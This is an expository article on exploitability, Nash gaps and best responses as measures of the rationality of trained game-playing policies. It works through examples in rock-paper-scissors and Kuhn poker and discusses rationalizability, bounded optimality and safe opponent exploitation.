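# Exploitability and best-response gaps as measures of how rational trained policies are

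## Best responses, Nash gaps and exploitability

Exploitability and the best-response gap are game theory scores for how well a player plays. The best-response gap is how much a player would gain by switching to its best strategy while everyone else plays as before. Exploitability is how far a player's results fall short against the opponent best suited to beat it. Computer scientists apply both scores to programs that have learned poker, Go and other games through reinforcement learning, or trial and reward. The scores bear on rationality because a rational player that knew how the others play, and cared only about its own payoff, would have nothing to gain by switching. What a small but nonzero score implies about a player is a separate theoretical question.

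### Policies and information sets

Both scores apply to a policy, which is a rule that gives the probability of each action in every situation a player can face. Game theorists usually call this a "strategy". In chess, a situation is the position on the board. A poker player cannot see the opponent's cards and so does not know the full position. *Accelerating Best Response Calculation in Large Extensive Games* (Johanson, Waugh and colleagues, 2011) therefore defines a policy over information sets. An information set contains all the game positions that a player cannot distinguish, given what it has observed. Two deals that differ only in the opponent's cards belong to one information set, so the player must use the same action probabilities in both.

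Games with simultaneous moves fit the same description. *OpenSpiel* (Lanctot, Lockhart and colleagues, 2019), which documents a software library of games and learning algorithms, shows how to turn rock-paper-scissors into a turn-based game. The first player writes a move on a piece of paper and lays it face down, then the second player does the same. The second player chooses without knowing which of three positions the game is in, so those positions form a single information set.

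### The best-response gap and Nash equilibrium

Suppose two players follow policies π₁ and π₂, and u₁(π₁, π₂) is player 1's average payoff when they play each other. A best response to π₂, written b₁, is a policy that maximizes player 1's average payoff against π₂. There may be several best responses, all with the same average payoff. *Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues, 2020) points out that fixing one player's policy turns the game into a single-player decision problem, with the opponent as part of the environment. At each information set, the best responder can take whichever action has the highest average payoff, so it never needs to randomize.

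A best response is computed using every probability in the opponent's policy, but not the opponent's hidden cards. A program that used those cards would win more than any legal player could, so its winnings would overstate how exploitable the tested policy is.

The best-response gap of each player is the difference between what the best response earns and what the current policy earns:

gap₁ = u₁(b₁, π₂) − u₁(π₁, π₂)

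gap₂ = u₂(π₁, b₂) − u₂(π₁, π₂)

A gap is never negative, since a player always has the option of keeping its current policy. A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies, one per player, in which every best-response gap is zero. If no gap exceeds some small number ε, the policies form an ε-Nash equilibrium. The sum of all players' gaps goes by the name NashConv, or Nash gap:

NashConv = gap₁ + gap₂

With more players, the sum has more terms. NashConv is zero exactly at a Nash equilibrium, and researchers commonly plot it over training to see how fast an algorithm approaches one.

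### Game value and exploitability

In a two-player zero-sum game, whatever one player wins the other loses, so u₂ = −u₁. Games of this kind have a property that most others lack. Player 1 has some policy that guarantees an average payoff of at least v₁ against any opponent, and player 2 has some policy that holds player 1 to v₁ at most. The number v₁ is the game value for player 1:

v₁ = max over π₁ of min over π₂ of u₁(π₁, π₂) = min over π₂ of max over π₁ of u₁(π₁, π₂)

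The game value for player 2 is v₂ = −v₁. Neither has to be zero, because the rules may favor one seat. A policy that loses a little from the worse seat may still be playing perfectly. Exploitability allows for this by measuring how far a policy's worst-case result falls below the game value:

exploitability of π₁ = v₁ − u₁(π₁, b₂)

where b₂ is the opponent's best response to π₁.

The trouble with this formula is v₁. Finding the value of a large game is in general as hard as finding an optimal policy for it, as Timbers and colleagues observe, and anyone who had an optimal policy would have less need of the score. NashConv gets around the difficulty. Written out in full, the sum of the two gaps contains the terms −u₁(π₁, π₂) and −u₂(π₁, π₂), which cancel in a zero-sum game. What remains is

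NashConv = u₁(b₁, π₂) + u₂(π₁, b₂)

Adding the two policies' exploitabilities gives the same expression. The sum is [v₁ − u₁(π₁, b₂)] + [v₂ − u₂(b₁, π₂)]. The game values cancel because v₂ = −v₁, and because u₂ = −u₁, the remaining terms equal the two best-response payoffs, u₂(π₁, b₂) + u₁(b₁, π₂). (The version Timbers and colleagues print is missing a minus sign in the last step.) We can therefore compute the sum from two best responses, one for each player, without knowing the game value.

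For a pair of policies, exploitability is NashConv divided by two. In *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025) interpret it as the average winnings of a worst-case opponent who plays each seat half the time. Johanson and colleagues derive the same measure from poker, where players swap positions after every hand. Any positional advantage cancels over two hands, so the two hands together have a value of zero, and exploitability is the average of the two best-response payoffs.

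Exploitability needs a small correction in games where the two players' payoffs add up to a constant other than 0. Chess programs, for example, usually score 1 for a win, 0.5 for a draw and 0 for a loss, so the payoffs add up to 1. Lanctot and colleagues subtract this constant from the sum of the two best-response payoffs before halving. Without the subtraction, two perfect chess players would appear to have an exploitability of 0.5.

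### A worked example

Consider a game of rock-paper-scissors in which the winner gains 1, the loser loses 1, and a tie gives both players 0. The game value is zero by symmetry. Suppose a policy plays rock with probability 1/2, and paper and scissors with probability 1/4 each.

An opponent who always plays paper wins the half of games in which the policy plays rock and loses the quarter in which it plays scissors, for an average of 1/2 − 1/4 = 0.25 per game. Always playing rock earns 1/4 − 1/4 = 0, and always playing scissors earns 1/4 − 1/2 = −0.25. Mixing the three moves cannot help the opponent, since a mixture earns a weighted average of these figures. Always playing paper is therefore the best response, and the policy's exploitability is 0.25.

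If both players use this rock-heavy policy, they break even on average, but each could earn 0.25 by switching to paper. Both gaps are 0.25, NashConv is 0.5, and exploitability is 0.25.

If player 2 changes to the uniform policy, which plays each move with probability 1/3, player 1's gap is zero, because every policy breaks even on average against uniform play. Player 2's gap is 0.25, because always-paper would beat player 1's rock-heavy policy by that amount on average. Player 2 has the gap even though player 1's policy is the exploitable one, because a player's best-response gap measures how much more it could gain against its actual opponent, while its exploitability measures how much a different opponent could take from it. In a zero-sum game, the two measures have the same total across players, but they can divide that total in opposite ways.

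| Policies in use | Gaps | Sum (NashConv) | Average | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both uniform | 0 and 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Rock-heavy against uniform | 0 and 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.25 |
| Both rock-heavy | 0.25 and 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Both always rock | 1 and 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

The bottom row shows the highest exploitability possible in rock-paper-scissors. Rudolph and colleagues note that any policy that never randomizes reaches this maximum.

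### Sum, average or maximum

Researchers use "exploitability" for all three scores in the table. Fu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *No-Regret Strategy Solving in Imperfect-Information Games via Pre-Trained Embedding*, use it for the sum of the two best-response payoffs. *Strategically Efficient Exploration in Competitive Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2021) calls the same sum "total exploitability". Li, Schultz and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models*, average the gaps over the players, which for two players gives half that sum. Liu, Farina and Ozdaglar (2026), in *Computing Equilibrium beyond Unilateral Deviation*, take the largest gain that any player could make by deviating alone. *Approximating Nash Equilibria in Normal-Form Games via Stochastic Optimization* (2023) also defines exploitability as the largest gap,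 and uses the sum as an upper bound on it in a proof.

All of these scores reach zero at the same policies, but they differ in what a small nonzero value guarantees. If the largest gap is 0.1, the policies form a 0.1-Nash equilibrium by definition. The same is true if the sum of the gaps is 0.1, since no single gap can exceed the sum. But if the average over two players is 0.1, one player might have a gap of 0.2 and the other none, so the policies are guaranteed only to form a 0.2-Nash equilibrium.

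Figures from different papers therefore need converting before they can be compared. In *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in OpenSpiel*, Walton and Lisy (2021) tried to reproduce published results for about a dozen algorithms. Some of the original papers reported NashConv, others reported exploitability, and some gave poker results in a special unit, so they used NashConv divided by two for all two-player games.

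### The unit for poker

Poker winnings and losses are measured in mbb/h, or thousandths of a big blind per hand. Johanson and colleagues write this as mb/g, for milliblinds per game. The big blind is the larger of the two bets that players must post before seeing any cards. In heads-up (two-player) poker, one player posts the big blind and the other posts half as much, and they swap roles after each hand.

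A policy that always folds is a convenient check on any published figure. Against the best response, it loses 1 big blind in one seat and 0.5 in the other, for an average of 0.75 big blinds per hand, or 750 mbb/h. Johanson and colleagues list this average as its exploitability. Timbers and colleagues list 1.50 big blinds for the same policy because they report NashConv, which adds the losses from the two seats instead of averaging them. A reader who missed the difference would conclude that one group found the policy twice as weak as the other did.

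Always calling, so that the player matches every bet and never folds or raises, works as a second check. Johanson and colleagues computed an exploitability of 1,163.48 mbb/h for it in limit hold'em, the variant with fixed bet sizes. Doubled and converted, that is 2.33 big blinds, which is the NashConv that Timbers and colleagues give. Their caption names limit hold'em, although their text describes the no-limit game, in which players choose how much to bet. The agreement suggests that the caption is right, at least for this policy. (Always folding costs the same in either variant.)

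Johanson and colleagues cite a rule of thumb among professionals that a strong player should aim to win at least 50 mbb/h. Always folding loses fifteen times that amount. Always calling is more exploitable than always folding, and always raising is the most exploitable of the three, at 3,697.69 mbb/h.

### Why match results only rank

The usual way to judge a game-playing program is to have it play other programs. Tournaments are easy to run and follow, but Johanson and colleagues argue that the results are hard to interpret because they can be noisy, depend on the criterion for winning, and be cyclic. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, always-rock loses to always-paper, which loses to always-scissors, which loses to always-rock.

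When policies beat each other in a cycle, their ranking depends on which ones enter the tournament. In a rock-paper-scissors tournament with one always-rock player, one always-paper player and two always-scissors players, rock wins two of its three matches and takes first place. Replacing one scissors player with a second paper player puts scissors first, although no policy has improved. All of these policies have the worst possible exploitability. A player that picks each move with equal probability has an exploitability of zero, but it would break even on average against every one of them and finish in mid-table.

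Elo gives each player a single number and predicts results from the difference between two players' numbers, so it cannot represent a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Lanctot and colleagues included a different ranking method in their library partly for this reason, and Li and colleagues still avoided Elo in 2026 when they compared search algorithms across more than 400 games. Rudolph and colleagues also complain that researchers have no agreed set of opponents, which makes match results hard to compare between papers.

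An absolute score is even more useful in self-play, where a policy trains on games against copies of itself. A policy's record against its own copy doesn't measure its quality, since always-rock ties with always-rock just as uniform play ties with uniform play. Training can also cycle, with a policy that favors rock shifting toward paper, then scissors, then rock again. Rudolph and colleagues warn that this cycling can leave plain self-play with maximally exploitable policies, though well-tuned self-play methods held up against more elaborate alternatives in their experiments.

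Poker programs with similar match results can differ widely in exploitability. Johanson and colleagues measured the exploitability of entrants to the 2010 Annual Computer Poker Competition. Rockhopper, the top-ranked program, had an exploitability of 300 mbb/h. One version of Hyperborean lost to Rockhopper by 3 mbb/h, with a margin of error of 2, yet its exploitability was only 135. PULPO lost to Rockhopper by 9 mbb/h, and its exploitability was 399. The two programs did almost equally well against Rockhopper, but PULPO was about three times as exploitable as Hyperborean. The amount one opponent wins from a program is only a lower bound on that program's exploitability, and in these matches the bound was very loose.

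Timbers and colleagues found something similar in Leduc poker, a miniature version of the game. They trained a policy with A2C, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and played it against a near-equilibrium policy. The A2C policy lost an average of 0.72 units per game over 1,024 games. Its NashConv was 4.78, slightly worse than the 4.74 of a player who chooses every action at random. Half the NashConv, which is comparable to a loss per game, is 2.39, more than three times what the near-equilibrium opponent won. In liar's dice, a bluffing game with hidden dice, the match loss was 0.655 and half the NashConv was 0.79, so the match loss was much closer to the worst case. Timbers and colleagues compare the match losses with the full NashConv, which makes the gap in liar's dice look larger than it is.

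Policies of very different strength can have the same absolute exploitability score. In chess, a strong program that loses to one particularly clever line of play has the same exploitability as a program that always resigns, because a best responder beats both every time. Timbers and colleagues give this example and suggest also looking at how much training an opponent needs before it learns to win.

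## Theory: what a small gap implies about a rational player

### The guarantee against any opponent

In a two-player zero-sum game, a policy with exploitability e earns on average at least the game value minus e, whoever the opponent is. The proof follows from the definitions. No opponent policy π₂ leaves player 1 with less than the best response b₂ does, so

u₁(π₁, π₂) ≥ u₁(π₁, b₂) = v₁ − e

where the last step rearranges the definition of exploitability. Li and Huang (2026), in *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits*, apply the same argument to a poker program that changes its policy between hands. The bound holds even if the opponent knows the program's current policy and adapts to it, because a best response already makes full use of that knowledge.

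A poker policy with an exploitability of 10 mbb/h, averaged over the two seats, will lose at most 100 big blinds on average to any opponent over 10,000 hands if it alternates seats, although bad cards can make it lose more in a particular match. In one seat alone, it could fall short of that seat's equilibrium value by up to 20 mbb/h on average. The guarantee does not hold in games with three or more players.

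The guarantee limits how badly a policy can do. It doesn't show that the policy earns what a rational player would earn against a given opponent, because rationality in the usual sense depends on what the player expects that opponent to do.

### Best responses to beliefs

In decision theory, a rational player chooses the action with the highest expected payoff given its beliefs. In a game, those beliefs include probabilities for the other players' actions, so a worst-case opponent matters only to the extent that the player expects to face one.

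Always playing rock has an exploitability of 1, the highest possible in rock-paper-scissors, but it is rational for a player who believes that the opponent will play scissors, because it is a best response to that belief. Uniform play has an exploitability of zero. It is still irrational for a player who expects to meet the rock-heavy policy from the earlier example, since that player gives up an expected 0.25 per game by not choosing paper.

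But the belief in scissors may itself be unreasonable. Bernheim and Pearce independently asked which beliefs a rational player could hold about other rational players, Bernheim in *Rationalizable Strategic Behavior* (1984) and Pearce in *Rationalizable Strategic Behavior and the Problem of Perfection* (1984). Bernheim assumes that every player assigns probabilities to the others' choices and maximizes expected payoff. He also assumes that this is common knowledge, meaning that all the players know it, all know that they all know it, and so on without end.

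These assumptions rule out policies in rounds. A rational player uses only policies that are best responses to some belief, so we delete the rest. The players know this about each other, so no one can believe that an opponent will use a deleted policy. We then delete any remaining policies that were best responses only to such beliefs, and so on. The policies that survive every round are called rationalizable. Bernheim notes that with two players, this procedure is equivalent to repeatedly deleting strictly dominated policies, which do worse than some alternative whatever the opponent does.

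In rock-paper-scissors, the procedure deletes nothing. A player can choose rock because it expects scissors. It can expect scissors because it thinks the opponent expects paper, and it can think so because it believes the opponent thinks the player expects rock. These reasons repeat in a cycle, and every choice in the cycle is rational. Two players whose rationality is common knowledge can therefore both use a maximally exploitable policy.

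Bernheim concludes that equilibrium play rests on a psychological hypothesis about what people expect, which may be plausible in one game and implausible in another. He gives an example with four moves per player in which the only equilibrium pays each player 3. If both players use only their first and third moves, and each is equally good at guessing what the other will do, they average 3.5. (Both players can gain in this way because the game is not zero-sum.)

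Rationalizability can also be too permissive. Bernheim credits Mark Machina with a zero-sum game in which two players each name a positive integer and the lower number wins. Naming 1 never loses, so it is the only sensible choice. Yet every integer is rationalizable, because a player can name 50 believing that the opponent will name 51. Exploitability matches the intuitive answer, since it is zero for naming 1 and maximal for always naming any other number. Bernheim accepts that the other choices look untenable but maintains that they are not strictly irrational for a player who is certain that the opponent will name a higher number. Pearce proposes a stronger form of rationalizability for players who are "cautious" as well as rational.

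### What players must know to reach equilibrium

Aumann and Brandenburger (1995), in *Epistemic Conditions for Nash Equilibrium*, identify kinds of knowledge that are enough for equilibrium when rationality alone is not. They start by observing that players are in equilibrium if each is rational, knows its own payoffs and knows which policies the others have chosen. Each player is then choosing a best response to the others' actual policies, which is the definition of a Nash equilibrium.

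Players rarely know each other's choices in advance. Aumann and Brandenburger prove a theorem for two players that instead assumes they know each other's beliefs. Suppose two players, Rowena and Colin, each know the other's payoffs, know that the other is rational, and know the probabilities the other assigns to each action. If Colin thinks Rowena might take a certain action, that action must be optimal given her beliefs about him, because he knows her beliefs and payoffs and knows that she is rational. The same holds for every action that Rowena thinks Colin might take. Their beliefs about each other therefore form a Nash equilibrium. With three or more players, the theorem needs stronger assumptions.

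The equilibrium in this theorem consists of the players' beliefs, and the players need not randomize. In rock-paper-scissors, Rowena and Colin could each believe that the other is equally likely to make any of the three moves. Every move is then optimal, and Rowena could rationally decide on rock. Her policy would have an exploitability of 1, but Colin cannot inspect it and so cannot take advantage. A fixed computer program has less protection, since opponents can study it over many games. This is a practical reason to care about a trained policy's exploitability, even if rationality does not require a low score.

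Equilibrium play does not prove that the players are rational. Aumann and Brandenburger stress that their conditions for equilibrium are sufficient but not necessary, and that players can "blunder" into equilibrium without knowing much about each other. In one of their examples, both players are rational and in equilibrium, yet one believes there is a 1/2 probability that the other is irrational.

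Players might also acquire the missing knowledge by playing repeatedly. Bernheim is skeptical, because a repeated game is a new game with its own strategies and equilibria. He does prove that if players respond to each other's last choices, play settles into or very near the rationalizable set, though it may never reach equilibrium. In rock-paper-scissors, players who follow this rule keep cycling through the three moves, as self-play training can.

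Kang (2026), in *Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably*, reaches a more hopeful result for language-model agents in infinitely repeated games. The agents learn to predict the others from past actions and come to respond almost optimally to their predictions. Kang proves that they eventually play close to a Nash equilibrium along the course the game actually takes. The proof assumes that the agents' initial beliefs allow for how the others actually behave. It also excludes games with no equilibrium in fixed actions, such as rock-paper-scissors. Many of the games in which exploitability is most useful are of this kind, since players have to randomize to avoid being predictable.

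### Winnings left with weak opponents

A policy with low exploitability can miss a large profit when its opponent plays badly. Let e₁ and e₂ be the exploitabilities of the two players' policies. A best response to player 2 earns v₁ + e₂, and player 1's current policy earns at least v₁ − e₁. Subtracting one from the other gives

gap₁ ≤ e₁ + e₂

If both policies are nearly unexploitable, player 1 can gain almost nothing by switching policies. But if player 2 is weak, player 1's gap can be large even when e₁ is zero.

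A policy can have almost no exploitability and still have a very large best-response gap against a particular opponent. In Leduc poker, Timbers and colleagues used CFR+, an equilibrium-finding algorithm, to produce a policy with an exploitability of about 0.00001. This policy beat a weak A2C policy but won only about 30 percent of what a best response would have won, a gap of 1.67 units per game.

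Timbers and colleagues report the share as 87 percent in liar's dice, but their published results give 83 percent. By either figure, the equilibrium policy missed out on much less of the possible winnings than it did in Leduc poker.

Timbers and colleagues attribute the missed winnings to equilibrium play in general rather than to CFR+. An equilibrium policy profits only from actions that are mistakes against that policy. If several actions do equally well against it, an opponent can mix them in any proportions without doing worse. So uniform play in rock-paper-scissors wins nothing on average, even against an opponent who always plays rock.

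### Trading safety for winnings

A player who has seen signs of weakness in an opponent can choose a policy between equilibrium play and a full best response. The restricted Nash response, a method from 2007, does this to allow for the possibility that the player has misread the opponent. Li and Huang define it through an altered game in which the opponent must follow the player's model of it with probability p and can play any policy with probability 1 − p. The player then uses its equilibrium policy for the altered game. This is ordinary equilibrium play when p = 0 and a best response to the model when p = 1.

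If the opponent plays rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each, the restricted response at p = 0.75 is to play rock with probability 1/3 and paper with probability 2/3, and never play scissors. The table compares this response with three alternatives.

| Response to the rock-heavy opponent | Average winnings | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform play | 0 | 0 |
| Restricted response | 0.167 | 0.333 |
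| Always-paper in two games out of three, uniform in the rest | 0.167 | 0.667 |
| Always paper | 0.25 | 1 |

The restricted response earns two-thirds of the available profit with one-third of the maximum exploitability. Randomly switching between always-paper and uniform play earns the same amount but is twice as exploitable. The restricted response avoids scissors, which loses to the rock the opponent is expected to play, and includes some rock in case the opponent switches to scissors.

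This kind of caution is consistent with decision theory, because a restricted response is a best response to the belief that the opponent follows the model with probability p and otherwise plays skillfully against the player. A player who is unsure about its opponent can therefore be rational without playing either the equilibrium policy or the best response to its model.

Li and Huang built a program that applies the idea during play. It tracks how often an opponent takes each action and changes its model of the opponent only when the evidence shows a clear departure from equilibrium. It then computes restricted responses at several values of p. Before using a response, it calculates the response's exact exploitability and rejects it if that exceeds a set limit. This check does not depend on the model, so a wrong model can reduce the program's winnings but cannot push its exploitability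 over the limit.

The program played 800-hand matches of Leduc poker against 24 opponents made by distorting an equilibrium policy. The limit was 0.15 chips per hand. By the last fifth of a match, the program was winning an average of 0.209 chips per hand more than equilibrium play guarantees. A best response with full knowledge of the opponent would have won 1.169 more, so the program won about 18 percent of the possible gain. Another program used the same evidence but played a best response to its model half the time. It gained slightly more, 0.227, but its exploitability reached 2.04.

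Li and Huang also tested the program against opponents that tried to exploit its adaptation. One recalculated its best response whenever the program changed policy. Without a limit, the program lost an average of 1.79 chips per hand to this opponent. With the limit, its worst expected loss on any hand was 0.0633 chips, exactly the exploitability it had calculated for its policy at that point. Another opponent played weakly at first and then switched to a best response. It won 1.25 chips per hand from the program without a limit and 0.009 from the program with one.

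The program's main drawback was that it adapted slowly. Detecting that an opponent takes an action 28 percent of the time instead of 10 percent requires roughly 1,000 observations, and 800 hands provided only tens of them for each type of situation. Of the 12 opponents with small biases spread throughout their play, the program adapted to one within 800 hands and to seven within 5,000. The safety check also works only in games small enough to compute an exact best response, which excludes full-size poker.

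In *StratFormer*, Caen, Winands and Soemers (2026) trained a neural network to recognize and exploit opponents, without an exact safety check on each policy it used. In Leduc poker, the network won an average of 0.106 big blinds per hand more than an equilibrium policy did against the same 12 opponents. Its largest gain, 0.821, was against an opponent who raised far too often. Against one who called slightly too often, it did 0.171 worse than the equilibrium policy. Caen and colleagues tested safety by playing the network against an equilibrium policy, where it did 0.050 worse than the equilibrium policy did against itself. This is weak evidence about the worst case, because an equilibrium policy isn't tailored to an opponent's weaknesses.

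### Mistakes in situations that good play avoids

*Rationalizability and Correlated Equilibria* distinguishes two opposite criticisms of Nash equilibrium. Bernheim and Pearce object that it excludes behavior rational players could choose, while other theorists object that it includes behavior no sensible player would choose. Even a best-response gap of zero allows bad moves in situations that never arise when both players follow their policies.

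The zero-sum game below is a small example. The numbers are player 1's payoffs, and player 2 receives the negative of each.

```
Player 1
├── Stop ............ 1
└── Continue
    └── Player 2
        ├── Take .... −5
        └── Decline .. 0
```

Player 1 should stop, since stopping gives a payoff of 1 and continuing gives at most 0. The game value for player 1 is therefore 1. If player 1 continues anyway, player 2 should choose Take and win 5.

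Now suppose player 2's policy is to choose Decline. Player 1 still does best by stopping, so player 1's gap is zero. Player 2's gap is also zero, because player 1 stops and player 2 never moves. The two policies form a Nash equilibrium, and player 2's policy has an exploitability of zero, even though Decline earns 5 units less than the best action at player 2's only decision.

The minimax guarantee still holds, and it limits how bad the hidden mistake can be. If player 1 continues and player 2 declines, player 2 gets 0, which is still better than its equilibrium payoff of −1. If player 1 instead received 3 when player 2 declined, player 1 would continue on purpose, and player 2's exploitability would rise to 2. A policy with zero exploitability can therefore fail to punish an opponent's error, but it never leaves the opponent better off than in equilibrium.

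Game theorists have stricter definitions of equilibrium that rule out Decline. One is Reinhard Selten's subgame perfection, which requires the policies to form a Nash equilibrium in every subgame, including those the players never reach. A subgame is a part of the game that begins at a position both players can identify and contains everything that can follow from it. Here, player 2's decision is a subgame, and its only equilibrium is Take.

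Subgame perfection adds little in poker, because hidden cards keep the player who must act from fully knowing the position at any point after the deal. Selten's trembling-hand equilibrium covers such cases. It requires every player to give each action at least a tiny probability, as if a hand might slip, and takes the limit of the resulting equilibria as these minimum probabilities shrink to zero. In the example, if player 1 continues by mistake with probability ε, declining lowers player 2's average payoff by 5ε. Player 2 therefore prefers Take for every positive ε, and the probability of Decline falls to zero in the limit.

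It is debatable which mistakes a rational player should prepare for. Bernheim points out that the trembling-hand idea makes sense only if players believe the others can make mistakes. He reports that Pearce suggested allowing only mistakes that lead to choices a player could rationally justify. In the example, no belief can justify continuing, so player 2 would have no reason to prefer Take if they considered only mistakes of this kind.

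This issue matters in practice when a trained program will face people or weaker programs. If an opponent continues in one game out of ten, player 2 gives up an average of 0.5 per game by declining, even though its exploitability is zero. Self-play may never correct the mistake, because a policy that has learned to stop gives its opponent little practice at responding to Continue. Kang's convergence result has the same limit, since it covers only the situations that the agents reach.

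### Rare but expensive errors

Exploitability is an average, so a large error adds little to it if the error depends on a rare chance event. Suppose a poker policy is perfect except on one deal in 100,000, when it loses 100 big blinds. Its average loss is 0.001 big blinds per hand, or 1 mbb/h. A policy that lost 0.001 big blinds on every hand would have the same exploitability. In general, a policy with exploitability e can lose an amount L with frequency up to e/L.

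The calculation changes if the opponent can cause the error. A third hypothetical policy loses 100 big blinds whenever the opponent opens with a particular unusual bet. Ordinary opponents make that bet once in 100,000 hands, but a best responder makes it every time. The table assumes the bet costs nothing to make and the policies are otherwise perfect.

| Error in the policy | Average loss to ordinary opponents | Exploitability |
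|---|---|---|
| Loses 0.001 big blinds on every hand | 1 mbb/h | 1 mbb/h |
| Loses 100 big blinds on one deal in 100,000 | 1 mbb/h | 1 mbb/h |
| Loses 100 big blinds after an unusual bet | 1 mbb/h | 100,000 mbb/h |

Low exploitability rules out large errors that an opponent can trigger at will, but it does not rule out large errors that occur only after a rare deal of the cards. Match results against ordinary opponents do not distinguish the three policies.

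Li and Huang found an error of this sort hard to detect in a larger version of Leduc poker. They inserted isolated blunders into equilibrium policies. An exact best response won between 1.30 and 1.39 chips per hand against three of the altered policies. Their adaptive program won nothing extra from any of the three in 800 hands, because the situations with the blunders came up too rarely for it to confirm a weakness.

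Whether a rare, expensive error is irrational depends on when we judge the player. Before the deal, a player who cares only about its average winnings should be indifferent between losing 0.001 big blinds every hand and losing 100 on one deal in 100,000. But on that one deal, the player chooses an action that is 100 big blinds worse than an available alternative. A small average gap therefore shows that the policy as a whole is close to optimal, but not that every decision in it is.

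### Whose payoffs?

Every gap depends on the payoffs the researcher specifies. If the player has different goals, the gap may reflect that difference rather than a failure to pursue its own goals.

A player with 100 chips can take a bet with an even chance of winning 60 or losing 50. Accepting gains 5 chips on average, so a player who declines has a gap of 5 if payoffs are measured in chips. But if the player values its stack by the logarithm of its size, a standard way to model risk aversion, accepting changes the expected value by ½ ln(1.6) + ½ ln(0.5), or about −0.11. Declining is then the best response, and the gap is zero.

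Risk aversion also undermines the definition of exploitability. If both players are risk-averse, the game is still zero-sum in chips but not in utility, so the minimax guarantee applies only to expected chip winnings.

Because the gap depends on the payoffs, it is too easy to defend a policy by changing them. If a player values every outcome equally, any policy has a gap of zero. A gap is therefore informative about rationality only when there is independent evidence of what the player is trying to achieve. For a trained program, the training reward is an obvious source of that evidence.

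### Unlimited computation and bounded optimality

A best response is the best policy that exists, whether or not anyone could find it. Timbers and colleagues put the number of decision points at about 10¹⁶⁰ in no-limit poker and 10¹⁷⁰ in Go, so no one can work through them all. Rationalizability is comparably demanding because it requires an infinite chain of beliefs about beliefs. Bernheim proves that a long enough finite chain gives almost the same policies, but he doubts that people reason through enough steps for the result to apply in practice.

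In one game, player 1 can either pass, which gives both players 0, or publish the product of two secret prime numbers, each about 300 digits long. If player 2 names the primes, player 2 wins 1. Otherwise, player 1 wins 1. Some policy for player 2 gives the right answer for every possible number, so publishing has an exploitability of 1, and by that standard player 1 should pass. But no publicly known method can factor such numbers on ordinary computers in a reasonable time, so player 1 will win by publishing against any opponent it is likely to meet.

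Bounded optimality is an alternative standard that takes such limits into account. The computer scientists Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian developed it in the 1990s. They proposed judging an agent by the program it runs, compared with the other programs that would run on the same machine. Let M be the machine, E the environment in which the agent works, and V(l, M, E) the expected payoff from running program l on M in E. A program l* is bounded optimal if

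V(l*, M, E) ≥ V(l, M, E) for every program l that M can run

Time spent thinking counts in this comparison, because a program that takes too long gets a lower payoff. A chess program that loses to perfect play has a large best-response gap, but it can still be bounded optimal if no other program would do better on the same phone against the same opponents.

One can limit the opponent's computing power in a similar way. The score would then use the lowest payoff against the policies an opponent could run within a given computing budget, rather than against all policies. In the factoring game, publishing earns 1 less than the game value against an unlimited opponent and 1 more than it against an opponent with ordinary computers. A larger budget can only make the score worse, so the score is informative only if the budget is stated.

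Bounded optimality also has drawbacks. It requires a description of the environment, which in a game includes the program's likely opponents. A program that is optimal against today's opponents may lose badly to a new one, whereas the minimax guarantee holds against any opponent. Proving that a program is the best one for a machine is also rarely feasible. Russell and Subramanian therefore defined a looser version that lets the program run on a machine faster by some constant factor. In sufficiently difficult environments, the program must then do at least as well as any program on the original machine.

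The choice of machine can also make the standard too lenient. If a machine can run only one program, that program is bounded optimal however badly it plays.

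## Exact computation in poker and other traversable games

In some games, a computer can go through every possible situation and find the exact best response to a policy. The exploitability it calculates is then the policy's true worst case.

### Working backwards through information sets

A best responder in poker knows its opponent's policy but not the opponent's cards, so at each information set it needs to know how likely each hidden position is. An opponent who bets only with good cards, for example, is more likely to hold good cards after a bet.

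Johanson and colleagues describe the standard method as a walk through the game tree. On the way down, the program weights each hidden position h by its reach probability r(h), which is the probability of the deal multiplied by the probabilities of the fixed policy's actions leading to h. The product leaves out the best responder's actions because the program still has to choose them.

The program then works backwards from the end of the game. It multiplies each final payoff by the weight of its position, and adds up the branches wherever the opponent acts or chance deals a card. At each of the best responder's information sets I, it compares the available actions by their totals:

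W(I, a) = sum over h in I of r(h) × u(h, a)

Here u(h, a) is the average payoff from position h if the best responder takes action a and then follows the choices the program has already made for later situations. The program keeps the action with the largest total. It has to work backwards from the end of the game because the value of checking, for example, depends on what the best responder will do if the opponent bets. The total at the start of the game is the best-response payoff.

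### A worked example in Kuhn poker

Kuhn poker is a three-card game with only 12 information sets. Each player puts one chip in the pot and receives a jack, queen or king. Player 1 can check or bet one more chip. After a bet, player 2 can call or fold. After a check, player 2 can bet or end the hand by checking. If player 2 bets, player 1 can call or fold. If no one folds, the higher card wins.

Suppose player 2 calls a bet with a king or queen and folds a jack. If player 1 checks, player 2 bets only with a king. The table shows player 1's average winnings for each card and each way of playing it.

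| Player 1's card | Bet | Check, then fold to a bet | Check, then call a bet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jack | −2 | −1 | −1.5 |
| Queen | −0.5 | 0 | −0.5 |
| King | 1.5 | 1 | 1 |

Suppose player 1 holds a queen, checks and faces a bet. Each deal has probability 1/6. Player 2 always bets a king here and never bets a jack, so the king has weight 1/6 and the jack has weight zero. Calling therefore contributes 1/6 × (−2) = −1/3 to player 1's expected value, while folding contributes 1/6 × (−1) = −1/6, so the best responder folds.

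The best response is to bet with a king, and otherwise to check and fold to a bet. It wins an average of (−1 + 0 + 1.5)/3 = 1/6 chip per hand.

The game value for player 1 is −1/18. Player 2 can hold player 1 to this amount by changing its policy to call with a queen only one-third of the time and to bluff with one-third of its jacks after a check. Player 1 can guarantee −1/18 by always checking, then calling a bet with every king, one-third of its queens and no jacks. Player 2's original policy therefore falls short of the game value by 1/6 + 1/18 = 2/9 of a chip per hand.

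Its two mistakes contribute equally to this loss. Calling with every queen raises player 1's average with a king from 7/6 to 3/2, which lowers player 2's average over all hands by 1/9. Never bluffing raises player 1's average with a queen from −1/3 to 0, which lowers player 2's average by another 1/9. But if player 1 uses an equilibrium policy, it gains nothing from either mistake and still averages −1/18, so even a very long match against that policy would not reveal them.

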